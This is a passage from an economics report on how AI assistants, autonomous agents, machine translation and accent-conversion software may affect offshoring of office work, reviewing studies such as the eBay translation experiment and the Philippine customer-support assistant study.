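Baldwin's forecast of a wave of offshoring assumes that generative AI is an assistant, as many economists still described it in 2024. Ide and Talamàs model an assistant as "non-autonomous" AI, which can answer questions but cannot take on a claim itself. Because it has no other use, its price falls to zero when compute is plentiful, and the people it helps keep the gains. With the values used in the table, an assistant with the knowledge to settle 85% of claims raises the least knowledgeable person's pay from 0.36 to 0.85, while an autonomous agent with the same knowledge raises it only to 0.43. The assistant cuts the most knowledgeable person's pay from 1.58 to about 1.24, while the agent raises it to 2.00.

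An AI's autonomy can change who gains from it, even if the AI knows no more than before. Ide and Talamàs use this to explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. The best-known experiments of 2023 and 2024 gave people an assistant, such as one that suggested replies to customer-service staff, and found that the least skilled improved most. Those findings may not apply to software that deals with customers on its own.

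The autonomous version of the model is the better guide to the long programming and office tasks that agents now do largely alone. It is harder to say whether these agents are basic or advanced. They can't be identified by the jobs firms give them, because advanced agents also do routine work in the model. For example, Klarna, a payments company, used OpenAI's models to automate more than 700 customer-service roles, which would be possible with either kind of agent.

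Berger and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, job adverts fell for white-collar work that needed little knowledge and rose for work that needed a lot. Ide and Talamàs cite this as a sign that firms treated early generative AI as a basic co-worker. But the 2022 version of ChatGPT could not do an office job alone, so employers may have been anticipating better software or reacting to something else.

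Current agents are probably closest to the advanced case in programming, where they now do work that firms used to give to senior staff. They are more uneven in claims work. An agent may have more information about medicine and insurance law than most examiners, but lack information about which hospital routinely sends the wrong form or when a manager will make an exception. People with that knowledge can still act as solvers, and they could be in Manila if they have worked for the same client long enough.

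An agent's autonomy also depends on what its employer allows. Ide and Talamàs note that most AI products fall between their two extremes. Their example is Harvey, a legal tool that reviews documents and analyses contracts but cannot argue in court. If an insurer requires a person to decide every disputed claim, even a very capable agent only assists with that decision, and the experiments with assistants are still relevant.

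## How much does language hold back trade, and what does machine translation change?

An American insurer that could hire claims examiners in Poland or Vietnam as easily as in Manila would have far more people to choose from. Economists have estimated how much trade language barriers prevent mostly by studying goods. They compare trade between countries that share a language with trade between countries that don't, or track how sales change when translation software improves.

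### The gravity equation

Countries trade more with each other when both are large, and less when dealing with each other is costly. The gravity equation puts this into a formula. Its name comes from Newton's law, in which attraction also grows with size and falls with distance. In a common version, one country's imports from another are:

imports = (importer's income × exporter's income ÷ world income) × (t × p ÷ P)^(1 − k)

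Here p is the exporter's price and P is the general price level in the importing country. The trade cost, t, multiplies the exporter's price, so a t of 1.12 means buying across the border adds 12% to the price. It resembles Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's friction multiplier, but applies to all trade between two countries instead of a single task. The last term, k, measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers in different countries, and is always greater than one.

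Because buyers can switch, a modest cost can prevent a lot of trade. If k is 5 and a language barrier adds 12% to the cost of importing, imports are 1.12^(−4), or about 64%, of what they would be without the barrier. Removing the barrier would raise imports by 57%, if nothing else changed.

Economists rarely observe the cost of a language barrier, so they estimate its effect from trade flows. They take logarithms and fit an equation of this kind to data on many pairs of countries:

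log(imports) = b × shared language − a × log(distance) + other ties + country effects

The country effects account for anything that makes a country trade a lot or a little with everybody, such as its size. If "shared language" is 1 for pairs of countries that share a language and 0 for other pairs, sharing a language goes with 100 × (e^b − 1)% more trade, where e is about 2.718. A b of 0.1 means 10.5% more trade, and a b of 1 means 172% more.

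In a meta-analysis of 81 studies, Peter Egger and Andrea Lassmann put b at 0.44, or 55% more trade. If k is 5, a language barrier that adds about 12% to costs would produce this result. Estimates for services are scarcer. Baldwin and Dingel's figure of roughly 50% more trade in business services among G20 economies corresponds to a b of about 0.41. The two results are close, although they come from different countries and periods. Both rely on a yes-or-no measure of shared language, which is crude and may hide a larger effect.

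### What it means to share a language

Melitz and Toubal (2014), in *Native language, spoken language, translation and trade*, used four measures of language ties to study goods trade among 195 countries between 1998 and 2007. They needed more than one because a common official language doesn't show whether people can talk to each other. India and Britain share an official language, yet most Indians don't speak it, and many Danes and Swiss could manage a conversation although their countries have no official language in common.

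| Measure | Score for a pair of countries |
|---|---|
| Official language | 1 if they share one, 0 if they don't |
| Spoken language | The chance that two people, one picked at random from each country, can understand each other in some language |
| Native language | The chance that two such people have the same mother tongue |
| Linguistic closeness | How similar the basic words of their different native languages are |

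A random Dane and a random Swiss person, for example, have about a 75% chance of understanding each other.

Using the four measures together helps separate the effect of communication from that of shared culture. People with the same mother tongue can talk easily, but they may also have relatives in common, trust each other more or like the same products. A Dane and a Swiss person who both learned English share only the ability to talk. So if, among pairs of countries with the same native-language score, those with a higher spoken-language score trade more, ease of communication must be part of the reason. If sharing an official language has a further effect, that would suggest that governments and media help by translating into and out of it.

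It is harder to tell why closeness between languages matters for trade. Dutch firms may trade with Germany because German translators are easy to find or because the two cultures are alike. Melitz and Toubal tried to separate these explanations by looking at distant languages. German is distantly related to Hindi and unrelated to Japanese, which might make Hindi slightly easier to translate into German but would hardly make German firms feel more kinship with India than with Japan. For goods such as wheat and oil, closeness mattered even among distant languages, which suggests that ease of translation was the reason. For goods that vary from one maker to another, such as clothes and toys, it mattered only among languages that were already similar, which suggests that kinship and trust were the reason.

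In the 2012 working paper, Melitz and Toubal estimated a b of about 0.5 for official language on its own, 0.78 for spoken language and 0.86 for native language. They also combined official language, native language and linguistic closeness into an index from 0 to 1, which had a b of 1.15. A rise of 0.1 in the index goes with about 12% more trade overall, 7% more for homogeneous goods such as wheat, and 13% more for differentiated goods such as toys.

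Machine translation can improve communication, but it can't vouch for a foreign supplier, as the supplier's relative in the buyer's country can. Melitz and Toubal found signs of such help when they accounted for the number of migrants from the exporting country living in the importing one. The index's b fell from 1.15 to 0.87, and shared native language no longer had a clear effect of its own. They associated roughly 25% to 38% of the total language effect with migrants. In their working paper, they attributed at least two-thirds of the effect to ease of communication alone. In the abstract of the published article, they conclude only that communication plays a distinct role and that translation and interpreters are significant.

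Office services are probably more like differentiated goods, such as toys, than like wheat, because a client has to learn about a particular supplier. If so, language should matter a lot for them. But trust and personal ties also matter most for differentiated goods, so better translation would remove only part of the barrier.

Melitz and Toubal found no special benefit from English once they had accounted for shared languages in general. This suggests that Manila's call centres gained from sharing a language with their customers, rather than from English in particular. Large exporters were also selling across language borders long before current AI. In 2004, 244 French firms sold to at least 75 countries each, and Melitz and Toubal estimate that these firms crossed about 31 language borders on average. They suspect that firms pay much of the cost of a new language only once, regardless of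 how much they sell. If so, cheap translation would help small firms most, because they have fewer sales over which to spread that cost.

These estimates compare different pairs of countries, and pairs that share a language often share other things too. Melitz and Toubal allowed for distance, borders, colonial history, religion, law and past wars, but no such list is complete. Trade also gives people a reason to learn a language. A more convincing test would change only the language barrier between two countries.

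### What happened when eBay improved its translation

In 2014 the online marketplace eBay came close to testing how machine translation affects trade when it replaced the software that translated American listings for Spanish-speaking buyers in Latin America. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) studied what happened to sales.

When a buyer in Peru typed a search in Spanish, eBay's software translated it into English, found matching American listings and showed their titles in Spanish. eBay used Bing Translator for this until its own system took over the searches in May 2014 and the titles in July. Bing had translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while the new system produced "women's clothing". When three linguists judged translations of the 500 most common searches, a majority accepted 84.4% of Bing's and 91.4% of the new system's.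 For titles, the acceptance rate rose from 82% to 90%, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*. Latin American buyers already had machine translation, so the study measures a moderate improvement in it.

*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, published in *Management Science* in 2019, concludes that the new system raised exports by 10.9%. The 2018 working paper put the increase at 17.5%, and people still quote both numbers. They differ mainly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues made different comparisons in the two versions.

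The working paper uses difference-in-differences to compare American sellers' eBay exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with those to other countries. The two had moved together over the previous year, which supports the comparison. As a check, the paper also uses total American exports to the same Latin American countries, on and off eBay.

| Compared with | Measure of exports | Six months before and after | Twelve months before and after |
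|---|---|---|---|
| eBay exports to other countries | Items sold | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| eBay exports to other countries | Dollar value | 13.1% | 17.0% |
| Total US exports to the same countries | Dollar value | 11.8% | 13.3% |

However, if Latin American buyers took items that other foreigners would have bought, such as a one-of-a-kind antique lamp, exports to the comparison countries fell and the estimate is too high. The working paper's 17.5% also combines the effects of better search and better titles, because it covers everything after May.

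The main method in the published version compares listings by title length. A longer title gives the software more to translate, so a better system should help it more. In an invented example, exports of items with five-word titles rise by 8% after the switch, and exports of items with fifteen-word titles rise by 18.6%. A holiday or a change in the exchange rate would affect both about equally, so the gap of 10.6 points is more plausibly due to translation. That works out to 1.06% for each extra word, which is the actual estimate MIT News reports. For a title of a little over ten words, the estimated increase in exports is 10.9%.

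An estimate in the working paper suggests where most of the remaining gap came from. It splits the increase into about 1.3 points for each word in the title and 5.4 points that did not depend on length. The increase for a ten-word title would then be 18.4%, close to the headline figure. Comparing long titles with short ones leaves out the 5.4 points. These were not statistically different from zero, so they may be due to chance, but they may also have come from better search or something unrelated to translation. The 10.9% is the safer estimate of what better titles did, though it may be too low for the whole system if better search helped short and long listings equally.

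### Which products and buyers responded

Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected better translation to matter most where language had been the biggest nuisance. Their comparison of countries bears this out.

| Larger increase in items sold | Smaller increase in items sold |
|---|---|
| Differentiated products, such as clothes and antiques: 18.7% | Standard products, such as phones and books: 12.5% |
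| Items under $10: 19.3% | Items of $200 or more: 13.4% |
| Less experienced buyers: 17.6% | Buyers who had spent at least $2,500 in the past year: 11.5% |

They explain the price pattern by assuming that a person buys an item if it is worth more to them than its price plus the effort of understanding the listing. Suppose a $10 phone case is worth $12 to a buyer and a $300 watch is worth $360. If understanding the title takes $3 worth of effort, the buyer skips the case but still buys the watch. Good translation therefore adds the sale of the case but doesn't affect the sale of the watch.

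Average prices fell slightly, possibly because American sellers faced more competition from one another. As a result, the number of items sold rose more than their total value, and buyers gained more than sellers. Something similar could happen to foreign office workers if translation lets many more of them bid for the same job.

eBay introduced similar systems elsewhere that year. According to the online appendix to *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), British exports to France, Italy and Spain rose by 13.9% in the comparison of countries, and the effect by title length was 0.8% a word. For exports from English-speaking countries to Russia, the figures were 17.1% and 0.5%. Russia annexed Crimea soon after the launch there, and sanctions followed, so the Russian result deserves less weight. The European one is a useful sign that the Latin American increase was not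 a fluke.

In every case, the exporters were in English-speaking countries. When eBay lowered a language barrier, American sellers gained customers in Peru and Mexico. Better translation can likewise help an accounting firm in Ohio win clients in Bogotá, or the reverse. Which flow would be larger depends on wages and skills, and eBay's data don't show which it would be for office work.

### From a product title to a month of accounts

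On eBay, the translated text is often just a string of nouns, such as eBay's example "Baby Toddler Kids Child Mini Cartoon Animal Backpack Schoolbag Shoulder Bag". A buyer can look at the photograph and ignore any word that makes no sense. A bad translation also doesn't affect the quality of the bag, because nobody had to discuss it with the buyer to make it.

An accountant who closes a client's books each month uses language to do the work itself. The accountant has to ask why an invoice is missing, understand an evasive answer and explain why the profit figure has changed. Melitz and Toubal suspected that translators and interpreters are far less effective in production within a firm than in trade between firms. They reasoned that immigrants who speak the local language well wouldn't earn so much more than those who don't if translation were an adequate substitute for speaking it. They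 wrote this in 2012, when a firm had to pay a person to translate every conversation. Free, instant translation weakens the argument, though it doesn't give the accountant a local colleague's background knowledge.

Mistakes also add up over a long document. An acceptance rate of 90% may be good enough for a catalogue, where a bad title loses one sale. Suppose a much better system gets 99 sentences in 100 right and its mistakes are random. A legal file of 200 sentences would still contain two mistakes on average, with an 87% chance of at least one. A client who can't read the original doesn't know where the mistakes are. If someone bilingual has to read the whole file, hiring abroad saves less money.

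This calculation overstates the problem for ordinary correspondence, where people can clear up misunderstandings. An accountant who reads about "living assets" can ask whether the client meant current assets. Many foreign professionals also read English better than they write it, so they can check the software's work in at least one direction. The danger is greatest when a mistranslation makes sense, as when "must" is translated as "may" in a contract.

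The eBay results suggest conflicting predictions for services. Differentiated products responded most to better translation, and accounting and legal work differ from one supplier to another. But expensive products responded least, and a year of accounting is expensive. A firm that spends $60,000 a year on a foreign supplier can afford a bilingual manager, so it may have already overcome the language barrier. If so, translation would increase trade in small jobs first, such as a $200 tax return. However, a large contract requires more communication, so its language costs would exceed the $3 of effort in the phone-case example. Sales of goods on eBay can't show which of these effects would be larger for services.

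Brynjolfsson warned against generalising too much from the result. He told MIT News that eBay needed few other changes in order to benefit. Buyers could already pay, leave feedback and receive a parcel, so better titles could raise sales almost at once. But an insurer that wants to use examiners in Poland has to change who answers which questions, who checks the files and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The 10.9% figure is good evidence that buyers respond to even a moderate improvement in translation, but the effect on accountancy could easily be larger or smaller.

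Frey is more optimistic about services. In an essay for the Convoco foundation, he argues that language barriers have cost about as much as formal trade restrictions such as tariffs, and that better translation could increase trade "especially in services". He imagines small businesses and professionals in places such as Nairobi and Dhaka bidding for foreign projects. Dhaka is the better example, because English is an official language in Kenya and many professionals in Nairobi already work in it, so they face a lower language barrier. His forecast also relies on evidence about goods and translators, which doesn't cover trade in services.

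### How good translation is now

No single score ranks translation quality across languages. Researchers often use BLEU, which measures how closely a system's wording matches a human translation. eBay's new system raised the BLEU score for English to Russian from 14.07 to 23.57, and for English to French from 45.03 to 48.15. BLEU scores are not comparable across pairs of languages, according to the online appendix to the eBay study, so the French translations were not necessarily twice as good as the Russian ones. Russian words have many endings, for instance, so a perfectly good translation may share few exact words with the human one.

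The linguists' judgments are easier to interpret. They accepted 91.4% of the new system's translations into French, 91.1% into Italian and 90.2% into Spanish. These figures are for short commercial text in 2014, when eBay's software used statistics to translate phrase by phrase. Today's large language models can process whole documents and follow instructions about tone or technical terms. They write fluent business prose in major languages such as Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese, and generally do well in Polish and Vietnamese too. They are less reliable in languages with little written text to learn from, such as Quechua or Lingala. Most of the countries that might newly compete for American or European office work have languages with plenty of written text.

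Fluency can hide errors, however. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of AI models' local knowledge in 31 languages, offers indirect evidence. It gave models the same questions in human and machine translation, and every model scored lower on average with the machine versions. Part of the drop may have come from the models' difficulty in carrying knowledge from one language to another. The ranking of the models was nearly the same with either translation (a correlation of 0.97), but the ranking of languages by difficulty changed somewhat more (0.88), so machine translation probably lowered scores more in some languages than in others.

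That test is more than a year old, and newer systems have probably narrowed the gap. It also measures whether a model can answer a question, not whether an accountant in Warsaw and a client in Cleveland can finish the month's accounts together. A firm thinking of hiring abroad needs to know how often translation leaves a misunderstanding and what it costs to fix. Both can vary as much between a routine invoice and a disputed contract as between Polish and Spanish. Live speech adds delays and accents, which matter more in a call centre than in a back office.

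### Fewer translators and less demand for foreign languages

If machine translation replaces language skills, the effect should appear first among people who sell those skills. The Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey looked for this effect in 695 US local labour markets after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app, and summarised their results in *Lost in translation* (VoxEU, 2025).

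One study compared places where interest in Google Translate grew a lot with places where it grew less, because the app became available everywhere at once, leaving no places without it to compare against. The study found that translator employment did worse where people used the app more.

People in a city might take up the app for reasons that also affect translators, such as a change in immigration. To deal with this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, which isolates the part of the app's spread that comes from an outside cause and should be unrelated to local demand for translators. This analysis and their placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one, both supported the result.

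Frey estimates that there were about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been. Most of these were jobs never created rather than layoffs. The total is less certain than the local pattern because translators can serve clients in other cities. If work moved from one American city to another, adding up the local differences would exaggerate the national loss. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, so the estimate reflects weaker software than translators face now.

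Machine translation also affected other occupations. Where it spread faster, employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese skills grew more slowly or fell. According to Frey, the declines were less severe in IT and engineering, perhaps because staff there still needed a language for complicated discussions. Those fields are also among the most heavily offshored, so if translation software replaced language skills less well there, it may have done less to open the work to new countries than one would expect from the average figures.

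Earlier figures seem to conflict with these results. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, followed online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, reported in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not reduced the number of postings, and concluded that translators were using AI to get more done. The two findings could both be true if demand for translation was growing fast enough to keep vacancies up while software took over some of the work. The American comparison estimates how many jobs there would have been without the app, which a count of vacancies cannot do.

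More recent American figures look worse for translators. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that around 2010 the number of translators nearly stopped growing and their pay began to fall relative to the average. Their numbers have since fallen. The timing fits Llanos-Paredes and Frey's explanation, although national trends alone cannot rule out other causes.

American figures alone cannot show whether the work went to software or abroad, as with the adverts for claims clerks in Ohio. A hospital that stops employing a Spanish translator may be using software alone, or it may be paying a translator in Mexico less to correct the software's drafts. Employers' weaker demand for Spanish is ambiguous too, because an insurer with translation software could serve Spanish speakers with its staff in Ohio or hire staff in Colombia who speak little English. Data on freelance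 translators' earnings in different countries would help distinguish these cases.

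## Does AI help bring foreign workers' output up to the domestic standard?

Translation software can let a claims examiner in Warsaw write to an American client, but the examiner's work must still be as good as the client would accept from an examiner in Ohio. AI can also help with this through quality assistance, which improves a worker's writing, analysis, code or speech while the worker remains responsible for the task. But examiners in Ohio can use the same software, so it makes offshoring more attractive only if it helps the foreign worker more. Few studies have directly compared workers in two countries.

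### Americans and South Africans on the same three tasks

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade, on which Baldwin partly based his forecast of a wave of offshoring. According to Baldwin's lecture slides, they hired 200 online professionals with at least a university education. Half were American and half South African, and half of each group used generative AI. Each person drafted an email, came up with a concept for an advert and analysed some sales figures. The researchers used language-processing software to help grade the answers for qualities such as professionalism, cultural sensitivity and technical accuracy.

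AI raised average scores in both countries, and it raised the South Africans' scores more. The Americans still did better on every task, with or without AI.

AI can change hiring decisions by narrowing the gap, even if it doesn't close it. Suppose AI raises the average American worker's score from 80 to 88 and the average South African's from 65 to 80 (these scores are invented). A client who needs at least 78 could previously hire only the American, but can now hire either and will probably choose the cheaper one. However, a client who gets used to American work at 88 may start to require 85, which would rule out the South African again. Baldwin expects all firms to use generative AI just to stay competitive, which would tend to raise the standard in this way.

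In a second round, Wade and colleagues paid American professionals to guess whether an American or a foreign worker had written each of the 600 answers. The professionals were right 60% of the time for answers written without AI and about half the time for answers written with it. The researchers concluded from this that AI makes the two groups more interchangeable.

The guessing result is weaker than it sounds, because judges would be right half the time by chance. They could score 60% by recognising only one answer in five with certainty and guessing the rest. Most of the South Africans' unaided work was already hard to identify, so AI had only a small difference to remove.

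The samples are also small, with 300 answers behind each percentage. If one judge assessed each answer and the answers were independent, the margin of error would be nearly six points either way. But each worker wrote three answers, and someone who writes like a South African in an email probably does so in an advert too. If each worker's three answers counted as one, the margin would be about ten points, as large as the difference between 60% and chance.

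The judges couldn't tell which answers were foreign, but the Americans using AI still got higher scores, so a difference in quality remained. Answers that borrow phrases from the same chatbot will sound alike whether or not the sales analysis is right. Grading software may also favour the kind of prose that AI writes, though human graders might do the same.

The experiment did not test translation, because English is the main language of business and university teaching in South Africa. AI may have helped more with American conventions, such as how blunt an email should be. A Polish or Vietnamese group would have had more to gain from help with language, but might also have started further behind. All three tasks were also short and self-contained, so nobody had to remember what a client had rejected the month before.

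### Customer support in the Philippines

A much larger study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer-support agents through months of real work for an American company that sells business software. About 80% worked in the Philippines, some for the company and some for outsourcing firms. The agents answered technical questions from small-business owners in the United States by text chat, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes.

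Between late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave 1,636 of these agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant's developer had trained it further on the company's chats, giving extra weight to those by top performers. It suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and on average agents followed 38% of them.

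Agents got the tool at different times because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and could hold only a limited number each week. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a difference-in-differences method to compare agents who had just received the tool with those who were still waiting or never got it. After adjusting for each agent's usual performance and growing experience, they estimated that the tool let agents resolve 0.30 more problems an hour, a 15% gain from a baseline of about two.

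Managers chose who got the tool first, and they tended to choose stronger agents. Before getting it, these agents already resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. The comparison accounts for this by tracking changes in each agent's own work. A different method, based on when the first member of a team got access, gave a larger gain of 0.55 problems an hour. These estimates cover only part of the workforce because some subcontractors did not record whether agents had solved the customer's problem.

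The weakest fifth of agents became 36% more productive, while the best fifth did not become significantly more productive, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. After two months with the tool, new agents did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who had never used it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents against others at the same employer, so the weakest fifth includes people who were weak by the standards of a Philippine outsourcing firm and leaves out strong agents in Manila. The 36% gain shows that AI narrowed gaps between colleagues. The main productivity results don't compare the two countries, so they don't show whether foreign workers caught up with Americans. AI would also narrow the gap between countries if foreign agents lacked the skills that weaker agents lacked, such as knowing which question to ask first.

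Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the English of customer service agents in the Philippines and the United States. They had Gemini, Google's language model, give each agent's messages two scores from 1 to 5, one for how easy they were to understand and one for how likely it was that a native speaker of American English had written them. "Have a blessed day", a common sign-off among Filipino agents, is correct English but unusual in American customer service, so it would lower only the second score. Both scores rose after agents got the AI tool, and rose more in the Philippines than in the United States.

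These agents already wrote good English, though. Before getting the tool, the middle half scored between 4.26 and 4.65 for sounding American, which left little room to improve. The study therefore cannot show what the tool would do for someone whose English was poor. The scores also include text the agents copied from the assistant, so part of the improvement reflects the assistant's English rather than their own. Gemini did the scoring, which means one AI was partly rating text written by another.

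Customers seemed to notice a difference. They asked for a manager in about 6% of chats before the tool was introduced, and these requests then fell by almost a quarter. Their messages also became friendlier, but their answers to satisfaction surveys hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not separate the effect of better English from that of better technical advice, since an agent who finds the right fix quickly will also face fewer angry customers.

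Agents who had used the assistant for a few months still finished chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but it suggests that a Philippine agent can learn from the assistant how the company's best agents handle a problem.

### Who uses AI to write scientific papers

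Scientists in many countries have to write papers in English, so their papers can show who wants help with writing. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines more than two million biomedical papers published between 2021 and 2024. It estimates the mix of human and AI sentences that would best explain the language of a large group of papers, rather than whether AI wrote a particular paper.

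| Where the authors worked | Estimated AI-written share before ChatGPT | Estimated share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Non-English-speaking countries | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| English-speaking countries | 5.7% | 17.1% |

Few scientists can have been using AI to write in 2021, so most of the "before" figures are probably false positives, and the changes are more informative than the levels. The share rose by 15.5 points in non-English-speaking countries and by 11.4 points in English-speaking ones. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Liu and colleagues put the average extra increase in non-English-speaking countries at only two points, so the scientists who presumably needed the least help with English took up AI almost as much.

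The contrast is sharper between individual countries. The average share rose by 3.5 points in the Netherlands, which ranks first for English proficiency among countries where English is a foreign language, and by 10.2 points in China, which ranks 91st. Among senior authors, who usually oversee a paper, those with fewer publications and citations also increased their use more. Liu and colleagues knew where scientists worked but not their native language, so an American working in Beijing counts towards China.

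In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) tested whether papers from non-English-speaking countries had become more like American ones. They treated a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained a word from a list associated with chatbots, such as "delve", and that word had become at least four times as common in the paper's field since 2021. They used a language model trained on scientific text to score how closely each of 5.65 million papers resembled American papers from the same field and year.

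The AI-assisted papers moved towards American writing by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024, compared with other papers in the same journal and year. Filimonovic and colleagues found a larger shift for languages further from English, as measured by Melitz and Toubal's index. The shift was also larger when no co-author worked in an English-speaking country, which would be expected if AI was partly replacing a colleague who used to correct the draft.

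The change is in the expected direction but very small. Papers already scored 0.82 out of 1 on average, and a rise of 0.4% is about a tenth of the typical spread between papers. The score reflects a paper's topic as well as its writing. The word list also misses people who use AI and then remove words like "delve", and they may be the ones who benefit most from it.

An office client cares less than a journal might about whether the writing sounds American, and more about whether the work is usable. The papers are better evidence of demand for writing help than of what an employer would gain by hiring abroad.

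### Accents and live translation on calls

Better writing doesn't help an agent on the phone. Accent conversion software shifts an agent's pronunciation towards a standard North American or British pattern in real time while keeping their own voice, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*. The software doesn't change the words, so an agent who has misunderstood the question will still give the wrong answer.

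Before call centres had accent-conversion software, workers in India and the Philippines often took accent training and adopted American names, according to *Sanas's AI White Voice*, a critique of Sanas, a company that sells such software. In May 2026, iPhone in Canada's *Telus Uses AI to Change Agent Accents. Rogers and Bell Won’t* relayed a Globe and Mail report that the telecoms company Telus was using software from Tomato.ai on its offshore agents' calls with Canadian customers. Telus said it wanted to reduce "accent-related friction" and that the software also helped protect staff from harassment.

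Canadian unions objected that the software keeps customers from realising that a company isn't hiring Canadians, according to Reevely's *Accent smoothing AI tools conceal customer service outsourcing, unions allege* (2026). UBC News' *Accentism for profit?* (2026) disputes Telus's reasoning. Telus cited customers who had trouble understanding "heavy foreign accents", but accent also affects how credible people find a speaker, so some of those complaints may reflect prejudice.

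The reason fewer customers hang up may not matter to a company deciding where to put a call centre, because it saves money either way. But the reason would matter if governments required companies to disclose the software, as labour advocates in Canada want. Customers who had struggled to understand the agent would still benefit, while those who didn't want to speak to someone abroad would know they were.

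The most specific figures from real calls come from Krisp, which sells accent conversion software. Krisp reports that the travel company Arrivia converted 26.1% more sales calls into sales and shortened calls by 4.4% after adopting the software. Krisp's account shows no comparison group, so a new sales script or a busy holiday season could have produced some of the gain. Measuring the software's effect reliably would require a trial that switches it on for some calls at random.

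Laboratory research is more independent, but it doesn't settle whether customers understand more. In tests of one new system, *AccentCanvas* (2026), speech-recognition software made more errors transcribing speech that more closely matched the requested accent. Software errors are only a rough guide to what people would mishear, but they suggest that changing an accent can make some words less clear.

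By contrast, listeners in *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) rated AI copies of voices as easier to understand than recordings of the same voices, and the improvement was larger for accented speakers. The copies were made from recordings, but a live converter has to work while the agent is still talking.

Ratings can also mislead. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026), listeners thought a general slowdown made speech clearer, but they got more words wrong when speech was slowed this way. A customer might likewise think a converted call went well but have written down the wrong policy number. A useful trial would check whether customers got the number right as well as whether they liked the call.

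Live speech translation is meant to remove the language barrier. A typical system turns speech into text, translates the text and reads it out in a synthetic voice, while newer ones can go from speech to speech more directly. All of them have to trade off speed against accuracy. In German, for example, the verb that says whether an insurer has approved or refused a claim may come at the end of the sentence, so the software must either guess the verb or leave the customer waiting in silence until it comes. Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", even a perfect translation of that text will contain the wrong amount.

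Baldwin's slides from December 2024 describe live translation as improving fast and soon to be widespread, and say one pair of translating earbuds is already close to simultaneous. Baldwin was forecasting the technology's progress, not measuring how well agents work with it. Even if the forecast proves right, live translation would help different workers from accent conversion, which mostly helps people who already speak English, as in Manila and Delhi. Live translation would expose those workers to new competitors.

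### Polished work, correct work and knowing the client

AI is better at improving the tone and idiom of foreign workers' writing than at correcting its content. A letter refusing a claim can be courteous and idiomatic but still wrong, and the errors that remain can be harder to spot. Before AI, a client could sometimes take a clumsy report as a warning to check the figures.

Filimonovic and colleagues cite work by Kusumegi and co-authors on scientific papers posted before peer review. Complex language used to go with better results in peer review, but among AI-assisted papers it went with worse ones. Employers who judge applicants by their writing face a similar problem.

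AI can also improve the substance of work. *AI can equalize, not eliminate fundamental abilities*, an economist's article in The Asset, describes an experiment in which people answered an email from their boss by analysing several sources of information. Those with only a high-school diploma did much worse than those with more education, but access to an AI assistant closed 75% of the gap, improving the content of their answers as well as the writing. This kind of help could be worth more than better grammar to a foreign worker who struggles to put together an analysis.

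Whether AI helps depends on the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers run with the Boston Consulting Group, found that AI improved performance on some consulting tasks but worsened it on others that seemed about equally hard. Baldwin's slides include the favourable results, a 25% saving in time and a 40% rise in quality. A client can't assume that suppliers or its own staff will do well with AI on one report because they did well on the last.

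People also differ in how well they use the advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues found that an AI assistant widened the gap in performance between entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. A support agent can see within minutes whether a suggested fix has worked, while an entrepreneur, or an accountant advising a client on tax, may not find out for a year.

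The effect of AI also depends on how work is divided between it and people. *The impact of GenAI on jobs and work organization*, a review of the evidence, describes a telemarketing study in which AI found potential customers and people then tried to persuade them. Stronger agents did better, but weaker ones could lose out because AI left them with a higher share of difficult cases. An offshore team that gets only the claims the software can't handle may face the same problem, even if the software would have helped the team with ordinary claims.

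A general chatbot also lacks information about the particular client, such as how one insurer settles disputes with one hospital. Short tests with emails and adverts require very little of this information.

The customer-support assistant went further because it was trained on the company's own chats. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, such as payroll and account access, which agents already knew well. It shortened them by 14% for moderately rare problems, where the assistant had enough examples to learn from but an individual agent had seen few. For the rarest problems the reduction was 11%, and the assistant offered no suggestion when it had too little information.

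A company with good records can therefore give a new agent in Manila some of the knowledge that people used to pick up by sitting next to an experienced colleague in Ohio. But it can also use the same records to train software that deals with customers on its own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a firm might hire more novices because they become productive sooner, or might build a system that replaces them.

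## How do clients choose whom to hire when anyone can write a good application?

AI can improve a foreign examiner's letters and reports, but a client has to choose the examiner before seeing any of that work. On freelance marketplaces, the client can usually judge only by a short written proposal, a price and a record of past jobs, and AI writing tools have made the proposal a less reliable guide to whom to hire.

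### Why a letter has to cost something

Economists call this kind of proposal a signal. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, mainly to explain why employers value education. An action can reveal ability if it is easy enough to be worth doing for able people but not for less able people.

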